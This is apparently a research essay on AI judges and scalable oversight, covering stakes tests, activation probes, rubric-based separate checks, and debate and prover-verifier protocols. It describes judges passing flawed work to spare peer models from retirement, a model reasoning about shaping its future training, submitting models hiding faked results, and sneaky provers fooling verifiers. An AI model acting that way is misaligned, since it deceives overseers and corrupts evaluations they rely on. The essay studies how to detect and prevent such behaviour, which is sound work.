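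The researchers also tested persistence by having a model build a tower that then falls down, and seeing whether the model rebuilds it or gives up. The equivalent for a judge would be to break its usual test script and see whether it finds another way to check the submission. Counting a judge's checks is less informative because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, language models can get stuck repeating an action.

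### Which goal the effort serves

A high value is welcome when $R$ is accuracy, because it means the judge opens the files it can find and runs the tests it knows how to run. It would be alarming if $R$ were the survival of the graded model. The formula measures effort towards whichever goal the researcher chooses as $R$, so a researcher testing a judge has to find out which goal the judge's effort serves.

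Consider two judges that each grade 50 sound and 50 flawed submissions:

| Judge | Sound work passed | Flawed work failed | Right verdicts | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 37 | 74 | 50 |
| B | 49 | 25 | 74 | 74 |

If both judges could get 82 right, both score 0.75 on accuracy. Let $R$ be the number of submissions passed. A random judge passes 50, and any judge could pass all 100. On the goal of raising $R$, judge A scores 0 and judge B scores (74 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.48.

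Judge B might have the goal of getting work passed, or it might just be bad at noticing flaws. Changing the stakes can distinguish these explanations. If B passes 74 submissions when a fail leads to retraining, but only 50 when nothing depends on the verdict, being bad at noticing flaws can't explain the difference.

A drop in the accuracy value can also be a warning. Adding a sentence about the stakes doesn't change what a judge is able to do. If it lowers the judge's accuracy from 74% to 66%, the accuracy value falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so the judge has stopped using some of its ability to judge correctly. It might be pursuing another goal, or the sentence might only have distracted it.

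Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main example is a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze. Its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese it can eat now, or an end to its hunger. Each description fits the same path, and one can always add more detail. They conclude that a goal-directedness score reflects how well an observer's chosen model fits the system, and isn't a property of the system alone.

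Everitt and colleagues' method deals with a related difficulty. A stone that can't move does equally well at reaching the cheese whatever its goal is, so its behaviour is no evidence of what that goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measuring abilities separately could, in theory, handle such cases. Measuring abilities doesn't help with the mouse, or with a judge whose goal could be the right verdict, the verdict a labeller would give, or as many right verdicts as possible over its lifetime. The judge would score about the same on labelled cases with any of these three goals.

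Their objection gets stronger when several agents respond to one another. If two mice are competing for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and the best move depends on what each expects the other to do. Their analysis shows that calculating the best move quickly becomes impractical. A judge faces a similar problem when the submitting model has learned what the judge looks for, because the best way to search then depends on what that model has learned to hide.

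The argument is convincing against treating one number as the amount of goal-directedness inside a judge, but it is weaker against a stakes test, which varies what depends on the verdict. If a judge fails a program when nothing depends on the verdict, but passes the same program when a fail would lead to the retirement of the model that wrote it, two observers may disagree about what to call this but can agree that it happened. They still have to decide which stakes to vary, because a test that only mentions retirement would miss a judge that favours models from its own developer.

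### Looking for goals inside the model

Researchers can also look for goals in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid of walls towards a goal square. They trained probes, small models that predict specific information from another model's activations.

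The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The model's activations contained more information about the layout and the longer plan before it reasoned in text, and more about the next move afterwards.

From its behaviour alone, the agent looked goal-directed but easily distracted. When a locked door blocked its way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. It may simply have learned that keys are usually useful, though an observer who saw only those moves might conclude that it wanted keys. Likewise, a judge that grades more leniently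 whenever it reads the word "retraining" could be reacting to a familiar cue rather than pursuing an outcome.

Probes could help show whether a judge that passes bad work missed the flaws or detected them and passed the work anyway, which verdicts alone can't reveal. If a probe shows that the judge represents a program as broken while its verdict is "pass", an honest mistake becomes less likely. Finding the stakes in the judge's activations would prove much less, because any judge that understood the prompt would represent them, even one that ignored them when grading. To test whether the stakes affected the verdict, researchers would have to change or remove that information inside the model and see whether the verdict changed.

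Probes also have part of the observer problem, because researchers must decide in advance what to train them to find. Rajcic and Søgaard make this objection to earlier work that trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed models from their activations. A grid where the agent can see every square and each position has a known best move is also far simpler than a repository with an unknown fault.

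### Reasoning about later training

These tests mostly concern what happens to the graded model. A judge that expects developers to train it on its verdicts might also consider what happens to itself. There is evidence from outside grading that a current model can reason this way. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might affect future models. They noticed this while reading transcripts from standard behavioural tests. They hadn't tried to elicit it, and the tasks mentioned neither training nor future models.

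In some transcripts, the model reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action taken now and make similar actions more likely later. In others, it reasoned about what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations and factored that into its decision. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep those goals and act on them later. Their best guess is that update-aware reasoning grew out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

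A judge that reasoned like this would be considering more than the present verdict. It might pass a borderline program to keep training from making it harsher in future, even if it didn't care about the program's author. Keeping its training cases separate wouldn't prevent this reasoning, because GLM-5.3 did it without being prompted about other episodes.

Højmark and Newman's examples make it less safe to infer a model's horizon from the rewards alone, but they don't establish how common such reasoning is in judges or how often it would change a grade. Because the tests were about general agent behaviour, they also support the earlier suspicion that a judge's concern for later consequences is more likely to come from its underlying model than from being trained to grade.

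### One model with and without search

None of these studies tests the same model as both a direct judge and an agentic judge under the same changes in stakes. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether agentic grading makes a judge take the consequences of its verdict into account.

A test could use 1,000 code submissions, half of them flawed, with labels the judge can't access. The direct judge would get a fixed package of files and test results. The agentic judge would get the same package plus tools and a disposable copy of the repository. Each judge would grade every submission three times, each time with a different note of the same length: a neutral note about record-keeping, a note that the submitting model will be retired if the submission fails, and a note that it will be retired if the submission passes. A question in a separate run, excluded from the results, would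 check that the judge understood the consequence of each verdict.

Let $N$, $F$ and $P$ be the shares of flawed work that a judge passes with the neutral note, when a fail retires the model, and when a pass retires it. Two quantities then separate a general softness from an attempt to influence the outcome:

$$\text{general leniency} = \frac{F + P}{2} - N \qquad\qquad \text{outcome pull} = \frac{F - P}{2}$$

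With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Judge | $N$ (%) | $F$ (%) | $P$ (%) | General leniency (points) | Outcome pull (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 | 25 | 24 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Agentic | 10 | 22 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

In these hypothetical results, the direct judge grades more leniently whenever the note mentions retirement, much as Gupta and colleagues' judges did under every kind of stakes. The agentic judge passes or fails work according to which verdict keeps the model in use. If real results looked like this, they would support the argument that agentic grading undoes myopia. If the outcome influenced both judges equally, that would suggest the underlying model is the cause instead.

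The experiment would have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in outcome pull between the judges, with pass rates near 20% and 500 flawed submissions under each note. Gupta and colleagues had at most 150 responses in each combination, which is too few to measure a three-point shift reliably. Researchers should also check the sound submissions, because a judge that took more care when the stakes were high would pass fewer flawed submissions and fail fewer sound ones, which would be fine.

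The agentic judge would not only have searched but also know more than the direct judge. A third arm could separate these differences by giving a direct judge the evidence that the agentic judge gathered with the neutral note. Researchers could also show evidence gathered under the retirement note to a fresh judge that had seen only the neutral note. If the fresh judge also passed the flawed work, the bias probably lay in the search, perhaps because the first judge stopped before running the test that would have revealed the flaw. If the fresh judge failed the work, the first judge had probably found the flaw and excused it.

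Reasoning length also needs to stay fixed, because agentic judges usually write more. In Second Look's tests on a task other than grading, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often.

It's hard to predict which judge would be more sensitive to the stakes. An agentic judge has more opportunities to favour an outcome, because it chooses what to check and when to stop. But the stakes affected Gupta and colleagues' judges most on borderline responses, and finding that a program crashes leaves much less room for doubt. Search might therefore reduce sensitivity to the stakes on work with a clear fault and increase it where the judge has to decide how much a fault matters.

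The experiment should also include judges trained to search, because testing only a general model with tools wouldn't show what judge training does. Xu, Chen and colleagues have already built nearly the right pair. They trained one judge to run code and another on the same data without code execution. Testing both, along with the untrained Qwen3 model they started from, would show whether rewarding a judge for right verdicts changes its outcome pull, and whether tools affect that change.

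## Replacing one agentic judge with many small separate checks

If search does make judges more sensitive to the stakes, a developer could try to get the same evidence without letting any one model run the whole investigation. One way is to replace the judge with many stateless checks. Each check asks a fresh model instance one narrow question, with no memory of the other checks, and ordinary code combines the answers.

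### From a rubric to a score

Someone first writes a rubric and splits it into yes-or-no questions. In the rubric that Starace and colleagues wrote for one reinforcement-learning paper, the top requirement is that the submission reproduces the paper. Below it is the requirement to implement the paper's methods, then a particular model, then that model's encoder. At the bottom is the requirement that the encoder rescale each reward to between 0 and 1 and sort it into one of 32 bins. The researchers kept splitting requirements until they thought an expert who knew the paper could settle each question in under 15 minutes. They ended up with 8,316 questions for 20 papers, with 69 in the smallest rubric and 1,963 in the largest.

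The next step is to choose the evidence for each question. In *PaperBench*, the type of question determines which files are eligible. An instance checking the code gets source files but no results, while one checking the results gets the files that the test run created or changed, but no source code. If the eligible files are too long, a model ranks them by relevance using only their names. Each instance also receives the whole paper and some neighbouring criteria, which is much more than the minimum. It answers pass or fail, and code then scores each requirement higher in the tree as the weighted average of the scores below it.

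Starace and colleagues compared these verdicts with human grades on five partial replications. The F1 score was 0.83 with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, and 0.49 for random answers. The o3-mini score was 0.94 on whether results matched the paper but only 0.72 on whether the code was right. Grading one submission cost about $66.

They also tried merging everything below the third level of the tree into broader questions. On one submission this cut the cost to a tenth and changed the score only slightly, but it worked badly in other cases. They expect more reliable judges to need less splitting.

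*Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses similar trees to grade web research, such as finding five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each of its 130 tasks has its own grading script, and the trees average 50 nodes, with 603 in the largest. One model call extracts a claim and its link from the answer, and another compares the claim with the cited page. Some requirements are critical, and the score $s(v)$ of a requirement $v$ depends on them:

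$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical item under } v \text{ scores below 1} \\ \text{average of the other items} & \text{if every critical item scores 1} \\ 1 & \text{if every critical item scores 1 and there are no others} \end{cases}$$

An answer that gets four of the five pieces of furniture right scores 0.8 if the total is within budget and 0 if it isn't.

A person rechecked 720 of the individual verdicts and disagreed with 35. On review, the person was wrong in 27 of those cases. Seven were real grading errors, four of them because the relevant text was in a collapsed part of a web page. The error rate of about 1% is impressive, but the evidence is easy to find in this task because the agents have to cite a page for each statement.

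A developer can also split the judging by aspect. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, built 20 checkers from two small models. Each checker looked at one aspect, such as logic or factual accuracy, and approved or rejected an answer without seeing the other checkers' verdicts. Code then picked whichever of 16 candidate answers had the most approvals from a subset of checkers chosen for the subject. On competition mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.7% with a single attempt, 59.0% when the most common answer was picked, and 66.0% with the checkers. In seven of eight comparisons, using varied checkers worked better than asking the best one repeatedly.

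In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explore the repositories behind 500 Python coding tasks and write a rubric for each task. The median rubric had ten criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 then used the rubrics to mark 7,291 patches without tools. It marked all the criteria for a patch in a single call, which is cheaper than using a fresh instance for each criterion but lets one answer influence another. When one patch for a task passed the official tests and another failed, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time.

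### How to combine the answers

Suppose a submission has to meet 20 requirements, and a separate check on each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. If every check must pass, the chance of accepting a perfect submission is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The average of the 20 answers is much more forgiving. For a perfect submission it centres on 0.95, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{20}} \approx 0.05$$

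But a submission that misses one requirement averages 0.905, which is less than one standard deviation lower. An average therefore can't reliably separate the two, even if the missing requirement is the only one that matters. Accepting work with one or two failed checks has the same problem:

| Rule | Perfect submissions accepted (%) | Submissions missing one requirement accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
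| All 20 checks pass | 36 | 2 |
| At least 19 pass | 74 | 40 |
| At least 18 pass | 92 | 76 |

Critical requirements like those in *Mind2Web 2* are a sensible compromise. If three of the 20 requirements are critical and the rest only affect the average, a perfect submission passes the critical checks 86% of the time, while one that misses a critical requirement passes them less than 5% of the time.

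Real rubrics are harder to satisfy than the one in this example, because some of their criteria are wrong. Gerek and colleagues scored the official fix for each of their 500 tasks, and only 59 met every criterion in the rubric for their task. A rule that all criteria must pass would have rejected the other 88%. Some fixes failed because a criterion required a particular approach that the task had left open. Others failed because the judge made a mistake, or possibly because the fix had a real shortcoming.

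Averages work better for comparing systems across many tasks. If a submission meets a share $t$ of its requirements, checks that are 95% accurate give it an expected score of

$$0.95t + 0.05(1-t) = 0.05 + 0.9t$$

The errors pull every score towards the middle but leave the order unchanged. Gerek and colleagues ranked 15 coding systems by the average score of their failing patches, and the order was almost the same as in a ranking by number of tasks solved.

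### When the checks share mistakes

A repeated check will usually give the same answer, whether or not it is right. When Gerek and colleagues had the same model mark patches five times with the same rubric, only 4.8% of its verdicts on individual criteria varied. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would therefore help less than it would if errors were independent. In that case, each majority answer would be right 99.3% of the time, and a perfect submission would pass all 20 checks 86% of the time.

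Checks on different requirements can also fail together, because they may depend on the same evidence. One task in the study was to change the default permissions for uploaded files, and several criteria depended on the same line of settings. Four patches changed only that line, all in the same way, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. Splitting the criteria into separate calls might have helped, but separate instances can still make the same mistake in reading the line.

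Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for how much independent information correlated judges provide. If there are $n$ checks and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent checks. The table applies this to the 20 checks, each still 95% accurate. The middle figure in the last column comes from the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes.

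| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent checks | Standard deviation of the average | Perfect submissions that pass all 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.05 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.11 | 68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 95 |

Shared errors make the strict rule less likely to reject perfect work, since the mistakes fall on fewer submissions. They also make the average less reliable and let seriously flawed work through more often. Suppose a submission is missing three required results. Three independent checks would all overlook this in only 1 of 8,000 cases, but if one false statement in the submission's documentation misleads all three, they could overlook it in 1 of 20.

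Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six strong ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges.

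*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of rubric judge. The judges may all have read the criteria too literally, or missed conventions that human raters take for granted, but the data could not distinguish between these explanations.

In these studies, several models answered the same question, whereas in rubric grading one model usually answers several questions. The correlations between errors could be higher or lower in that case. A developer can measure them by grading submissions with known answers and counting how often errors occur on the same submission.

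### What narrow questions miss

A narrow check can only detect the faults it covers. Lifshitz and colleagues describe an incorrect mathematics solution that one checker approved because it checked only for unit conversion errors, and the problem had no units. Such an approval does little harm when other checkers cover the error, but some faults aren't covered by any check.

Unrequested side effects are an obvious example, and judges in *AgentHorizon* often missed them too. One patch in Gerek and colleagues' data added a requested feature to Astropy, an astronomy library, but also put a malformed line in another method, which stopped the library from loading. The patch scored 0.943. A syntax checker would have caught the error. Rubrics for code often include questions about weakened tests, mass renaming and unnecessary changes to dependencies, but nobody can list everything a patch might break.

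Contradictions between parts of the work are harder to catch with separate checks. In the replication audit described earlier, a report credited one technique with an improvement while the evaluation code implemented another. One instance could correctly confirm the number and another that the code ran, without either catching the mismatch. Something similar could happen in *PaperBench*, because the instances that check results don't see the source code. If a program just printed the numbers from the paper, a results check might pass it. A code check might catch this, but failing that check would only lower the average score.

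A developer could add questions that compare two parts of the work, but there are too many pairs to cover. The largest *PaperBench* rubric has 1,963 questions, which make almost two million pairs. Someone has to decide which comparisons are worth making, perhaps by letting two opposing models argue over which ones matter.

Missing criteria are hard even to count. Gerek and colleagues note that reviewing a rubric can't reveal what its writer left out, so experts would have to list the requirements independently and compare the lists. Their study did not measure these omissions. A developer could add an open question, such as whether anything else is wrong with the work, but an instance that answers it well is acting as a critic and will probably raise false alarms as critics do.

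### Where the planning went

The model instances that mark the work no longer have to plan, but someone still has to decide what to ask and where the answer might be. In *PaperBench*, people did most of this. Each rubric took several weeks, with help from one of the paper's original authors, and the models available in early 2025 could not write reliable ones alone. For *Mind2Web 2*, a model drafted the grading scripts and people revised them in two rounds. The tasks and scripts took more than 1,000 hours of human work. In Gerek and colleagues' study, an agent wrote the rubrics, typically for 25 cents each.

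The first version of You and colleagues' survey treats rubric writing as part of an agentic judge's planning. Scores depend heavily on this planning. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* used rubrics to choose the best of 16 patches for each task. The chosen patch was correct about 54% of the time with rubrics from the strongest models, compared with 43% to 45% with rubrics from weaker ones. Changing the model that marked the patches mattered much less, with GPT-5-mini reaching 52.6% and GPT-5 at high effort 55.0%. When the rubric writer could not look at the repository, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on one set of patches and 1.4 on another. Gerek and colleagues likewise found that having the agent write a new rubric moved scores about four times as much as marking again with the old one.

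So a model still searches, but at a safer point. An agent that writes the rubric before any submissions arrive can't adjust it to help a particular one pass, though it could favour the coding style of a model it preferred. People can also read ten criteria before using them. But the agent then influences every later verdict. If it deliberately left out a criterion, there would be no false answer to notice, and the omission would look like any other.

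The submitting model can also influence which evidence gets checked, because it chooses its own file names and *PaperBench* uses those names to rank the files in long submissions. A model that faked its results could put the relevant code in a file with an unremarkable name, and the instances that grade the work might never receive it. A developer could reduce this risk by using code to trace which files the program loads.

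### Could separate instances act together?

Instances of the same model can share a bias without communicating. They have the same weights, so if the model tends to grade work leniently when another model faces retirement, every instance that knows about the retirement may do so. The correlated errors above show that models can err together without exchanging messages, but they are not evidence of a shared purpose.

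Separating the checks does make it harder for a model to pursue a shared goal discreetly. Suppose a submission meets 14 of 20 requirements and needs 16 to pass, and the model judges accurately except that it aims to pass this submission. A single judge could falsify exactly two verdicts. With separate checks, the six instances that find a failure can't see each other's results, so they can't coordinate on which two verdicts to falsify. If all six falsify their verdicts, the submission gets a perfect score. If each does so with probability one third, they falsify two verdicts on average, but at least two only 65% of the time.

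If an auditor rechecks five of the passes at random, the chance of finding at least one false pass is 54% when two of 16 are false and 87% when six of 20 are. The instances must therefore accept a higher risk either of failing or of being caught. If all 20 checks had to pass, all six instances would need to give false passes, but a single instance could then deliberately make the work fail.

To favour an outcome, an instance has to know what depends on the verdict and which answer would help, and the developer can also withhold this information. An instance asked only whether a function sorts numbers into 32 bins learns neither. In the peer-preservation experiments, Gemini 3 Pro marked wrong answers as right to lift another model above a threshold, which it could do only because it knew the threshold. Gerek and colleagues did not show their judge the weights of the criteria, so that the weights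 could not bias its answers.

Withholding context can make judgments worse, because an instance may need the paper to judge whether code is correct. *PaperBench* gives its judge the paper and tells it that it is grading a replication attempt. An instance might also recognise the submitting model from its style. A developer could test for shared bias by adding the same statement of the stakes to every question and counting how many answers change. If the changes cluster on submissions close to the pass mark, even though no instance is shown the total score, something in the evidence probably reveals it.

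### Work that suits separate checks

Separate checks work best when someone can list the requirements in advance and knows where to find each answer. Web research with citations fits this description well, as does checking whether a replication reports particular results. The developer must also be able to tolerate some errors. Choosing the better of two patches 83% of the time is useful for comparing coding systems over hundreds of tasks, but it is a weak basis for accepting one patch into an important program. For that, the developer should at least add a syntax check and run any existing tests.

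Separate checks are weakest on the kind of replication that made agentic judging attractive, because a rubric written in advance can miss surprises just as a fixed script can. But they can narrow the search for an agentic judge. In the case where the weights file was really a web page, the rerun's lower image-quality score would fail a check on the results, and the agentic judge would then have one specific discrepancy to explain.

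## Leaving the search to debaters and provers

Separate checks work badly when nobody can list in advance what might be wrong. A developer can instead have competing models search. Each looks for evidence for its own side and challenges the other side's, until the dispute comes down to one small question the judge can decide.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents play a zero-sum game in which they state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

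### From a long code change to one line

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large change to a program. One model, the coder, wrote the change, and another, the reviewer, wins by showing that the change is wrong.

1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
2. The coder traces the function on that input, step by step, and gets the right value.
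3. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the coder says.
4. The coder quotes the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge now only has to look up the version number, which might be on one line of a configuration file, instead of reading the whole change. A lone critic would have stopped after the first claim, leaving someone else to confirm it.

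Debates can be this short because they follow a single line of argument. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater that switches to a different argument loses, so the reviewer has to open with its strongest objection. If the coder wins, the judge learns that this objection failed. That is good evidence that the whole change is sound only if the reviewer could find the change's worst flaw.

### What a limited judge can decide

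Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need, to show how much debate could add to what a judge can decide. They assume the judge can only do calculations whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question. If one model supplies an answer, this judge can settle questions whose answers are easy to check, and each further round of argument extends that range. With a polynomial number of rounds and perfect play, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory in any amount of time.

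One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. She must also give a count for each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts that add up to it is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at each split, then tests whether that last number is prime.

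*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. It proves that for any problem its form of debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect only about $\log n$ bits of the transcript, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. Doubling the length of the question therefore adds only a fixed number of bits to inspect.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, could see only six pixels. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest agent and a liar each claimed a digit and revealed three pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. The judge sided with the honest agent on 88.9% of images, but this fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start.

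### Errors that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that debaters often lack this kind of knowledge. In their debates between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

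A simple example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, which may be far too hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. The dishonest debater can then split whichever claim they discuss in the same way.

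Barnes and Christiano also describe a general recipe for a dishonest debater. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and then repeats the process. Eventually, the debater either is defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

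The judge can't simply side with whoever says there is a hidden error, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge that checks 20 steps at random will miss it 98% of the time.

Some grading questions don't have this problem. If a replication's main result is wrong, a rerun may show that even if no one finds the bug. But a claim about why a new method works may depend on dozens of experiments and assumptions, and no single run would settle it.

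### Two attempts to repair debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden errors by making the debaters write out their reasoning in full. An honest debater can then provably win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a calculation with $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows as $T \log T$, while the number of human judgements does not depend on $T$. A person could therefore help train a model to draft legal contracts by judging a few sentences from each one.

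Their theory treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions, and they let the box include search results and replies from other software, so in principle a judge of agentic work would also need only a fixed number of tool results. But the debaters must be able to write reasoning that a careful person could check, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in a later paper that, for the code change, the coder would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

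Prover-estimator debate, the subject of that later paper, doesn't require the full argument. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, level by level, until the judge checks a claim at the bottom.

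Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, and both models know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

The estimator has therefore defended itself without finding the error.

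This creates a new difficulty, because the estimator can also cast doubt on an honest argument by lowering many probabilities slightly. The honest prover is protected only if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho \, \varepsilon$$

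and a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. In their example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to erase the majority, which gives $\rho = 4$. By contrast, a conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has $\rho = 10$, since one error in a random place always overturns it but gives each subclaim only a 10% chance of being wrong.

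The number of debates needed for training depends on $\rho$. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom. If $\rho$ is 4, training needs roughly $4^3 = 64$ debates to get a useful signal. If $\rho$ is 10, it needs roughly 1,000, about as many as it would need if it picked claims at random.

The guarantee has two parts. An honest prover receives at least a certain average reward against any estimator, provided its argument is stable and it can correctly answer every subclaim. A prover that often lies receives less against an estimator with somewhat more computing power, even if the argument is unstable. So if training finds the right equilibrium, the prover answers correctly almost all the time. In the theorem, the computation the estimator needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims per level, so that number has to stay small. In a July 2026 revision,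 the researchers fixed an error in the original proof by changing the definition of stability.

A replication supported by many independent results may be stable enough for this method, but a program that fails if any one line is wrong may not be. In that case, the protocol can reject correct work. This is safer than accepting flawed work, but it would make the judge less useful for the kind of code that most needs checking.

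### Provers that learn to be checkable

In a prover-verifier game, a prover writes one solution at a time, and a smaller verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems with known answers.

The same prover model was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a helpful role, and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a sneaky one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mix of solutions, including some from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it. In the main runs, the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

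They compared this with a prover trained only to get the right answer, which became very accurate but wrote longer and eventually largely unintelligible solutions. Contractors given 45 seconds to check each of these solutions became slower and less accurate as training went on. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check during training. By the end, they were about as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, though less often than those of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

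The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack them, and after the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Contractors got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust, and training became unstable when the verifiers were 10,000 times smaller than the prover.

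*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reduces the legibility tax by leaving the original solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. A similar translator could turn a long replication into a short list of commands, output files and matching results for a direct judge. But a translator trained on problems with known answers might do worse on research questions whose answers nobody knows.

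### What experiments on debate have found

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when the judge could see the text, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the debaters fetching evidence.

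Elasky and colleagues tested debate when nothing was hidden from the judge. A stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the model that gave the answer argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed. The table shows the change in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. It also shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached the right verdict:

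| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy (%) | Judge checked for itself, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

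The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance, and the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. In these pairs, the critic recognised correct answers better than the judge did, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, who often just summarised the critic's view.

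With only five pairs, this explanation is still tentative. It suggests that a judge can let another model find the objection but has to check the objection itself.

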